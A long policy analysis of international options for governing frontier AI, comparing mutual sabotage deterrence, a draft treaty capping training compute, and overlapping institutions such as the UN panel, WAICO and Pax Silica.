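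Crisis communication is the third requirement. The US-China incident channel is for warning of AI accidents, but an attacker would need to say that it had damaged one project deliberately, why, and what would make it stop. Covert sabotage makes this difficult. If a training run fails for no apparent reason, its developers may blame a software fault and start again, so the attack deters nobody. If they suspect sabotage but don't know who is responsible, they may blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja say both that MAIM works without attribution and that early attacks can signal that a rival has crossed a line. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but the targeted government can't learn from it what to do differently.

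Security at AI companies creates another conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, but MAIM depends on the same companies remaining vulnerable to foreign intelligence services. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might want the United States to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. That policy would be hard to defend to a legislature after criminals stole a model.

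An arrangement between the United States and China would also leave out Russia. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others' AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja say such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

### Does it solve the commitment problem?

MAIM is meant to stop a leading state from gaining the power to break its promises, which would make those promises unnecessary rather than more believable. In terms of the earlier bargaining problem, the weaker state acts, or threatens to act, before power shifts. This could work as long as AI projects remain visible to rivals and vulnerable to sabotage.

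Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, the United States would escalate. China would therefore have to limit its own projects too, and the United States would need to believe that it was doing so. The two governments would then have a mutual agreement to slow down, which would need verification like any other. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this argument. They want deterrence to hold for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify.

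| Problem | Would MAIM address it? |
|---|---|
| Promises undone by power shifts | Partly. It could prevent a decisive lead, but only while sabotage still works. |
| Racing among leading states | Partly. It discourages open bids for dominance but rewards secrecy and speed. |
| Coordination in an emergency | No. Governments would find it harder to tell an accident from an attack. |
| Control of private developers | Partly. A government that fears an attack has reason to restrain its companies, but nothing requires it to. |

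MAIM makes preventive attack a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja call such attacks preemption, but strategists usually reserve that word for a response to an imminent attack, and a research project that might bring dominance months or years later is a more distant threat. RAND's study of preventive attack treated these strikes as a danger to avoid, but under MAIM governments would prepare for them and announce the conditions for using them.

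Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They are right that a frightened state might attack even if no one had written a doctrine, and clear rules could make its behavior easier to predict. But some of their measures would add to the danger. A government that develops more ways to sabotage its rival and leaves its own data centers exposed makes attacks easier before inspections or agreed thresholds are in place to prevent mistakes.

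The order of these steps would therefore matter a lot. If governments agreed on thresholds and inspections first, the threat of sabotage could help enforce the agreement. Abecassis would also move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which outsiders can observe more easily than research. Violations would be clearer, and there would be more time to respond. But states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, because the line would stop its development well before it became dangerous.

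## Could a treaty that caps or bans frontier AI hold?

A red line at the chip factory would amount to a ban on frontier AI, and several groups have drafted treaties that would impose such a ban. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles that would stop every country from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

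### What the draft ban forbids

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training which model would have that ability, so the draft limits the amount of computation instead.

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
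| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to improve a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The cap is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the cap allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could keep using these models but could no longer improve them much. An international body could allow larger training runs for narrow purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

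To enforce the cap, governments would control AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the level where monitoring starts and two years to reach the cap. But such small clusters are hard to find. The draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster covered by the rule, but an appendix estimates that registering the smallest would take until the second year.

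A cap on computation would not stop progress in algorithms, so the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread over many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. An international office would classify each topic as controlled, meaning officials review the work, or prohibited. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in neighboring fields and place auditors in their organizations.

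Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The closest precedent for restricting such knowledge is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law violates the right to free speech.

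### Who decides, and who can escape punishment

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous decision. A technical body under the Council would track chips, inspect data centers and update definitions, and it would share everything it learned with both countries. The two countries would also continue to gather intelligence on each other.

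This structure reflects who has power over AI, but requiring unanimity weakens enforcement against the two powers, where it matters most. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consent, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. In contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

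Smaller members would have much less protection. A French university that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² operations would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and France would have no vote on the rules unless the two powers admitted it to the Council.

Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, though they could still rent supervised chips in member states. If any country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military strikes. The other members would promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression.

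The treaty would have no end date, but members would review it every three years. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it tried to build superintelligence afterward, the remaining members could still attack the project.

### Milder and older drafts

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as government AI safety institutes considered the risk acceptable. The institutes would test each model during its development, and states would have to pause the work if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

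*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" for temporarily halting large training runs. Part of it would be built into chips, which would stop after a permitted number of operations, but such controls are still immature.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
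| Trigger | Training above 10²² operations, or more than 16 H100s in one cluster | Training above a threshold that the safety institutes set | Training above an agreed threshold, with 10²⁵ operations as an example |
| Limit | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; restricted research | Pause if the risk is unacceptable | Temporary halt above the threshold |
| Verifier | A technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Safety institutes for models; possibly an international body for sites | Auditors who check supply chains and computing records |
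| Penalty | Loss of chips, sanctions, and force as a last resort | Left to each state | Fines and seizure of illegal chips |

In other drafts, the lowest threshold for regulation varies by a factor of 10,000. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets the strictest, at 10²¹ operations, and PauseAI sets the loosest, at 10²⁵. Under Tolga Bilge's proposal, only a joint international laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could use more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Bilge also worked on *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. It starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, to give governments time to build lasting institutions and researchers time to make AI safe.

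Support for a ban extends beyond the people who draft treaties. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) made the case for a ban again in May and suggested a path to a treaty. In the July letter, AI company employees asked governments only to slow development, not to ban it.

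### How a fixed threshold erodes

A compute cap limits what a model can do only while the computation needed for a given result stays the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run capped at 10²⁴ operations would achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computation at the start. That is 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the original GPT-4 took.

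In the study behind the estimate, Anson Ho and others at the research institute Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to an efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The table shows how many times larger than the cap a run at the start would have had to be to match a later run at the cap.

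| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8 | 6 | 19 |
| 3 times | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 5.3 times | 5.3 | 149 | About 4,200 |

Lowering the cap each year would solve the problem only temporarily, because the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall with it. At a threefold gain per year, the limit of 16 H100s would shrink to a single chip in two and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. The cap therefore depends on the draft's controls on research.

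Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, a gain equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar jump could make the cap too high before anyone had time to revise it.

The cap could erode even if the research controls mostly worked. If they cut the yearly gain from threefold to 20%, a run at the cap would still match a run 6 times larger today after ten years, and one 38 times larger after twenty. A ban that lasted decades would therefore need regular revision.

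Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review the threshold at least once a year, but efficiency could triple in a year. Scholefield and colleagues leave revisions to the safety institutes, and cite advice from Heim and Koessler to consider changes as often as every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the limit when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. This would base the limit on evidence, but the evidence would exist only after someone had built the more efficient model.

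The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body lower the cap immediately in urgent cases, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Scher and colleagues see this consensus requirement as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty. But a fixed cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve, so the veto favors whichever country wants more AI.

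Regulators may also face pressure to raise their thresholds. Ansari notes that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Governments could not use the same threshold for a law and a treaty if the law is meant for only the largest models and the treaty is meant to prevent a particular capability, because the law's threshold has to rise as the largest models grow, while the treaty's has to fall.

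### If a state breaks out

Like MAIM, a ban addresses the commitment problem by trying to prevent the shift in power. A state that broke the ban early would start well short of a decisive lead, so its rivals should still be able to respond.

How long they would have depends on how many chips remain in use. The draft lets large data centers keep running existing models. By its figures, a site with 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in less than three hours. A government that expelled the inspectors from such a site could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations there, more than 40 times the cap, in the five days the treaty gives it to answer a complaint. Companies have already trained models with that much computation without producing superintelligence, so five days would probably not be decisive, but several months of training with better algorithms might be.

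Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would require destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them. A state that broke the ban might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of safe uses of AI.

The withdrawal rules run into the commitment problem because they require a state to hand over its chips just when it has decided to pursue more powerful AI. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear program despite sanctions. The draft's commentary mentions stronger arrangements, such as mutual kill switches, chips that need several governments' approval to keep working, and data centers in third countries, but the draft doesn't require them.

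The draft also assumes that existing models are fairly harmless. According to its commentary, models in August 2025 did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. But by 2026 Anthropic was using its new frontier models to help develop their successors. A treaty that allowed such models to keep running would have to control what people used them for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive than checking for new training.

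The draft ban would help only with some emergencies. The technical body could pause a training run if the model showed worrying behavior, and a state suspected of cheating would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours. But if an older model broke into a foreign network, no article would require the government of the model's home country to warn the victim. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report harmful incidents, partly to build public support for a treaty, but they do not assign any international body to coordinate the response.

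The conditional treaty also has a trust problem. Scholefield and colleagues report that safety institutes may be able to test in depth only those models built by developers in their own country. China would then have to accept an American institute's judgment of American models, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's judgment of Chinese models.

| Problem | Draft ban | Conditional treaty |
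|---|---|---|
| Promises undone by power shifts | Partly. It could prevent a decisive lead, but large data centers would remain available to a state that broke out. | No. A model could pass every safety test and still give one state a decisive lead. |
| Racing among leading states | Yes, if they join and the ban holds. | Partly. Audits could stop reckless projects, but states could race with approved models. |
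| Coordination in an emergency | Partly. Inspectors could halt a training run, but not an accident with an existing model. | Partly. Companies would report incidents, but nobody would coordinate governments. |
| Control of private developers | Yes, in member states that enforce it. Large clusters and training runs would be under inspection. | Partly. Each developer would answer mainly to its own government. |

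### Would the leading states join?

The draft ban's best ratings depend on American and Chinese membership, and neither government was ready to stop AI development when Scher and colleagues wrote it. MIRI replies that political will often seems absent until a crisis, a near miss or public pressure creates it. Scher and colleagues also concede that the United States would lose its technological lead under the ban.

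MIRI suggests that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. In a second stage, they would set up secure lines between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only later. The incident channel they agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. But neither of the first two stages restricts how powerful AI becomes, so governments could complete both and still refuse a cap.

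A pause by the United States alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The two powers would therefore have to control both their own developers and everyone else's supply of chips.

Whether the treaty could last depends heavily on what leaders believe about superintelligence. The ban would be easiest to keep if both governments already agreed with MIRI that superintelligence would kill everyone. They would then face an assurance problem. If one government instead thought it could control the system, they would face an enforcement problem, and the ban would be hardest to enforce against that government.

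### Could enforcement start a war?

A ban backed by military force might start the kind of war it is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply, much as defenders of MAIM do, that frightened states might attack anyway and that clear rules could restrain them. The draft requires an attacker to try other measures first except in an emergency, explain its reasons publicly, limit the damage, and stop once the threat is gone. It also forbids using an attack to seize territory or change a government.

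These rules are better than none, but they bind only members, and a country outside the treaty would have no reason to accept a strike as legitimate. The draft appeals to the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. That right applies when an armed attack occurs, and governments disagree about how far in advance a state may act. The Council would review each strike, but the United States or China could veto any criticism of a strike it had carried out. The draft also cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran, unlike Russia or China, had no nuclear weapons.

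### What would a ban cost, and is it worth it?

The draft would preserve many of the benefits of AI. People could keep using today's models, and researchers could build specialized systems for medicine, science and industry. But general-purpose models would stop improving, and society would lose any benefits that later versions might have brought. Companies and financial markets would also bear costs. The 16-chip limit would affect some universities too, since MIRI says a well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster of about that size.

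A treaty might also reduce freedom, because governments would gain new powers to track researchers and decide what they may publish, and an authoritarian government could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but consider the alternative worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company would build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and remain under human control.

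Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction far too high. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These figures are judgments about something that has never happened, and experts disagree widely.

The decision also depends on how much risk a treaty would remove. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and a treaty would halve it if it held but has only a 30% chance of holding. Signing the treaty would reduce the risk to 8.5%. If enforcement added 1 percentage point to the risk of nuclear war, governments would have to weigh that against the 1.5-point reduction in extinction risk. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than a nuclear war with survivors would still choose the treaty. If the original risk were only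 0.1%, the same treaty would reduce it by 0.015 points and would be hard to justify.

Governments could also wait for more evidence of danger before pausing. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that delay makes a ban harder to enforce because more chips would be in circulation and governments might have built secret data centers. They estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China by 2025. These are good reasons to register chips early, which governments could do without a ban.

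The conditional treaty would sacrifice much less than the ban if development could continue until tests found a problem, but its terms leave some doubt about whether it could. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only when an institute determines that it does. If developers had to prove safety, the treaty might stop frontier development almost as completely as the ban, because, as the paper notes, Britain's AI Security Institute says tests cannot currently certify that a system is safe. A model whose dangers the tests missed could go ahead if the institutes had to prove danger instead.

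## Can several overlapping institutions do what no single one does?

A consortium, a ban and a system of deterrence each depend on one central arrangement, and the leading states have accepted none of them. Meanwhile, governments have set up a growing number of smaller bodies that each do part of the work. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them.

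Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004, in a study of who controls the genetic material in plants. For decades, breeders had treated seeds as a common heritage that anyone could use. In 1992 the Convention on Biological Diversity recognized each state's rights over the genetic resources on its territory. In 1994 the WTO's agreement on intellectual property required members to protect new plant varieties. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had its own seed rules. None of these agreements ranked above the others, so developing countries pressed their claims in the biodiversity talks, while countries with large seed and drug companies preferred the trade talks. Raustiala and Victor found that rules tended to conflict where two agreements overlapped, and that governments sometimes created a conflict deliberately to force a change in another agreement.

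In 2011 Robert Keohane and Victor applied the idea to climate change. They placed regime complexes between a single comprehensive institution and a set of unconnected ones. They argued that governments end up with a regime complex when their interests differ too much for one strong treaty. This looser arrangement lets some countries go ahead on one part of the problem and lets everyone revise the rules as they learn. Keohane and Victor thought only some regime complexes would be adequate, and judged them partly by whether the parts fit together, whether anyone is accountable, and whether the rules are clear enough to plan around.

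### One body or many

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect AI governance to develop in the same way. Their *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives three reasons why many bodies may suit AI better than one. Governments have to make progress on science, access and military use at the same time. They can choose different members for each task, so a small group can act where a universal one would stall. And they can begin with declarations and shared norms while a treaty is out of reach.

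Klein and Patrick want the overlapping institutions together to perform four functions. Three of them (scientific understanding, common standards and shared benefits) match the work of the Commission, the Governance Organization and the Collaborative. The fourth is collective security, which means deterring and responding to destabilizing uses of AI, including uses by states. None of the four models from 2023 has collective security as its main task.

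The drawback of overlapping institutions is that none of them is in charge. Klein and Patrick expect gaps and duplicated work, and warn that dissatisfied states may turn to another forum or build a rival one. They see cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers left its governance badly fragmented. They recommend negotiating shared principles early and including rivals in talks on some issues, as Britain did when it invited China to the first AI Safety Summit in 2023.

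In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to compare a central AI institution with several separate ones. A central body would have more political weight and spare governments from attending many meetings. But it might be slow and hard to reform, and the more demanding its rules were, the fewer states would join. They concluded that a well-designed central institution could be beneficial, but that being stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. This is a strong argument against hurrying to found a single organization, but a weaker one for expecting several organizations to manage tasks that governments have not given to any of them.

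### What exists in late 2026

| Institution | Members or signatories | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Reviews the evidence and publishes reports | Cannot tell governments what to do |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Brings governments together to discuss AI | Makes no binding decisions |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Eleven, without China | Shares test methods and data | Has no authority over developers |
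| Council of Europe convention on AI | European states and others, including the United States and Canada | Commits parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Leaves out national defense and has no inspectors |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | At least 37 states, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Promotes cooperation on AI governance and access | Has no known power to inspect or punish |
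| Pax Silica | 24 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU | Coordinates supply chains for chips, minerals and energy | Is not binding and does not include China |

According to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*, Secretary-General António Guterres concluded from the UN scientific panel's first report that safeguards are lagging behind capabilities. The Global Dialogue, which first met in July, has done the most to widen participation. Guterres said 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a debate on AI.

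The safety institutes promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to share evaluation data and develop compatible testing guidelines, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts their average budget at $10 million and their staffs at only a few dozen. The institutes also concentrate on what frontier models could do, and their mandates do not include monitoring systems already in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard wrote for Eticas, a foundation that audits such systems, so they have an interest in pointing out this gap. But the lack of monitoring matters for emergencies, because some faults appear only after release.

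China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be headquartered, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. China Central Television reported that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to the text of its decision in *Beijing Daily*.

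The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with seven signatories. It covers the physical side of AI, from minerals to chip factories, and members can invest together in AI projects. A looser American document, the AI Opportunity Statement, has 35 signatories, according to *Tug-of-War*, an August newsletter post from AI Central.

### Fifteen instruments on one map

To see where WAICO fits, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared it with 14 other international AI instruments and institutions. They read the founding document of each and scored how strongly it emphasizes several principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculated

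orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

They also scored breadth of membership from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (a universal body), and gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Six of the fifteen results show the range.

| Instrument | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery in place (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
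| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Western-led bodies tend to choose members by shared values or region and to concentrate on rights and safety. None of the eight in the sample centers its agenda on development, while six of the other seven instruments do. WAICO combines universal membership, no test of values and a focus on development. China's own 2023 declaration is the only other instrument in the sample that combines all three. Guey and colleagues conclude that AI governance is acquiring a second center. They think WAICO will probably act mostly as a caucus in which developing countries agree on common positions.

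There are reasons to be cautious about the orientation scores. The formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a document that gave full weight to all five would score +1, not 0. UNESCO's recommendation also scores +1. Guey and colleagues chose the fifteen cases to represent each bloc, and they had not yet checked whether other readers would score the documents the same way. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The sample also omits Pax Silica, so it includes no body focused mainly on chip supply.

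In June, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mostly developing countries and have little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mainly by advanced democracies. The July signatories largely fit the first prediction. The overlap is small, though Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

WAICO would also score higher for machinery today, because it now has a founding agreement and members. But Xinhua's summary of that agreement mentions no inspections, penalties or voting rules, and those would determine whether WAICO could do more than advise and assist.

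### Two requests for something more

Governments asked for further institutions twice in the autumn of 2026. On September 21 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which carries the names of 22 leaders. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request is for the international institution mentioned earlier, which would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

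Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text, however, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Nor do the signatories explicitly ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch, though Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement when his country leads the G20, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

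By November, 32 states and the European Commission supported the Call. On November 23, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked states to agree on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wants it within a year, with independent, credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would not be a treaty or a regulation (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Guterres hopes to make national systems compatible through comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from incidents (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

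The Nordic initiative could therefore lead to an organization that verifies, while the Bridgetown proposal would mainly connect countries' own efforts. Both are calls to begin talks. Guterres also proposed a fund to help countries build AI expertise, with a first target of about $3 billion. But the hosts' declaration names no donors, and there is no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* ("Greatest transfer of power in human history"). Guterres leaves office in December, so someone else will have to lead the talks.

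Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* ("Heads of state demand strict control of advanced AI") that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under European law and existing laws against hacking. Governments could enforce these laws while negotiating an agreement, but his warning against waiting for a new institution is fair.

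### Warnings add up, but decisions do not

Adding institutions helps when any one of them can do the task alone, but hinders when all of them must agree. Suppose three bodies each have an 80% chance of acting in time, independently of the others. If any one of them can issue a warning about a dangerous model, the chance of a timely warning is 99%. If all three must agree to shut the model down, the chance of a timely shutdown is only 51%. A fourth such body would make a warning even more likely but reduce the chance of a timely shutdown to 41%.

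Evaluation is a task of the first kind. A British institute might test a model for cyberattack skills while a Kenyan one tests it in Swahili, and each would learn something the other missed. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN panel, says that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Reporting is similar, as long as the reports use the same terms. If one government calls an event an "incident," another a "near miss" and a third a "malfunction," they may count it three times or miss the pattern.

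Some other tasks fail if a particular participant is missing. For example, a limit on frontier development that bound 32 countries but not the United States or China would leave most frontier development unchanged. The table applies the earlier test to the existing bodies taken together.

| Problem | Do the existing bodies address it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Promises undone by power shifts | No. A leading state would forfeit nothing to them by breaking its word. | Guarantors whose hold on the leader would survive the shift |
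| Racing among leading states | No. They can describe the danger, but none limits what both leading states build. | American and Chinese consent to a limit |
| Coordination in an emergency | Partly. They can share warnings and lessons, but none can direct a response. | A common trigger and an agreed decision-maker |
| Control of private developers | Partly. They can shape standards, which states with large markets may enforce. | Authority over training and internal use |

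Several guarantors acting together might in principle hold a leading state to its promises. In the earlier bargaining example, the leader gained 2.33 by breaking its word. Suppose three groups of countries each control something worth 0.8 to the leader, such as chipmaking machines, minerals or a large market. By withholding all three, they could impose a loss of 2.4, which is just enough to cancel that gain, but the threat fails if any group stays out. A fourth such group would raise the total to 3.2, and the leader would then have to win over two groups instead of one.

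Pax Silica's members, which include the Netherlands, a producer of chipmaking machines, control much of what such a threat would require. But the United States created the group to secure its own supplies, and could hardly lead the other members in punishing a US breach. Many allies would also hesitate to risk their security ties with the United States.

Overlapping bodies could do more to support mutual restraint if the United States and China first agreed to a limit. The UN panel could advise on which capabilities are dangerous, the safety institutes could develop ways to measure them, and a small US-China commission could settle disputes. Without that agreement, the institution in the Nordic proposal would struggle even to convene states at the right moment, because it could not observe the work inside American and Chinese laboratories.

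In emergencies, the countries with the least protection have the most to gain from a network. Before the Bridgetown summit, Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Regional centers could share staff and warnings, but they could not order a foreign company to stop its AI agents. The Bridgetown discussions also left out military AI, so handling the most dangerous misunderstandings would still depend on other arrangements, such as the US-China incident channel.

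Regulating private developers is the easiest of the four problems to divide among several bodies. One large market can force a company to accept independent testing, and other countries can use the results. Smaller countries have less influence alone. Mottley wants governments to buy AI systems only on the condition that they can switch them off, and thinks a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. If 30 small countries put the same terms in their contracts, a company would have more reason to accept them. None of these measures would cover a model that a developer trains and uses only internally.

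### How institutions strengthen and weaken one another

One institution can make its benefits depend on compliance with another's rules. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear equipment, agreed to supply only those non-nuclear-weapon states that put all their nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. The suppliers could not inspect a country themselves, but they could make sales conditional on inspections by the IAEA, which had no power to stop a sale. In 2008 the suppliers weakened the rule by exempting India, at the urging of the United States.

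French president Emmanuel Macron proposed something similar for AI in a message to the Bridgetown summit. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he wants market access to depend on accepting the principles of the Paris call, a declaration by governments and AI companies. The declaration has no sanctions, but if the EU adopted his idea, those who rejected the principles would be denied access to its market.

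A supplier that sets conditions on access has more trouble holding customers to them when another supplier makes the same offer without the conditions. American firms' use of Chinese models on the marketplace OpenRouter rose from about 11% of their traffic before February 2026 to more than 30% in some weeks. One start-up moved entirely to DeepSeek in June, while Washington was blocking foreign access to Anthropic's models. AI Central links the shift partly to Washington's order, but price probably mattered too, because the Chinese models cost 60–90% less.

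Shared standards are less dramatic but may be more useful. If ten countries recognized one another's safety test results, a developer could put the effort of passing ten separate tests into a single, more thorough one. But every country would then depend on the same test and could miss the same fault. Countries could reduce this risk by agreeing on what a test must measure while letting several institutes carry it out by different methods.

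A body with little authority can also steer others by bringing them together, endorsing their work or paying for it. Political scientists call this orchestration. The UN is trying to do this. Guterres has invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to contribute to the scientific panel's work, according to Elbalad News, and the UN supports a network of 27 training and research centers. But an orchestrator needs something to offer, and the proposed fund has no money yet.

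The freedom that lets institutions specialize also lets governments avoid the ones they dislike. A state whose developer failed one body's test could seek approval from a more lenient body and present it as equally good. This practice, known as forum shopping, sometimes exposes a bad rule or allows a better one to develop. In safety testing, it could also lead bodies to compete by making their tests easier. Guey and colleagues describe a further step, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of the old ones. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call this competitive regime creation.

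### Choosing between Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica and WAICO could in principle coexist, because Pax Silica deals with supply chains and WAICO with rules and training. A country can belong to both without contradicting itself, as Kazakhstan does. It joined Pax Silica on June 25 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president was also among the first to sign the Call for Control.

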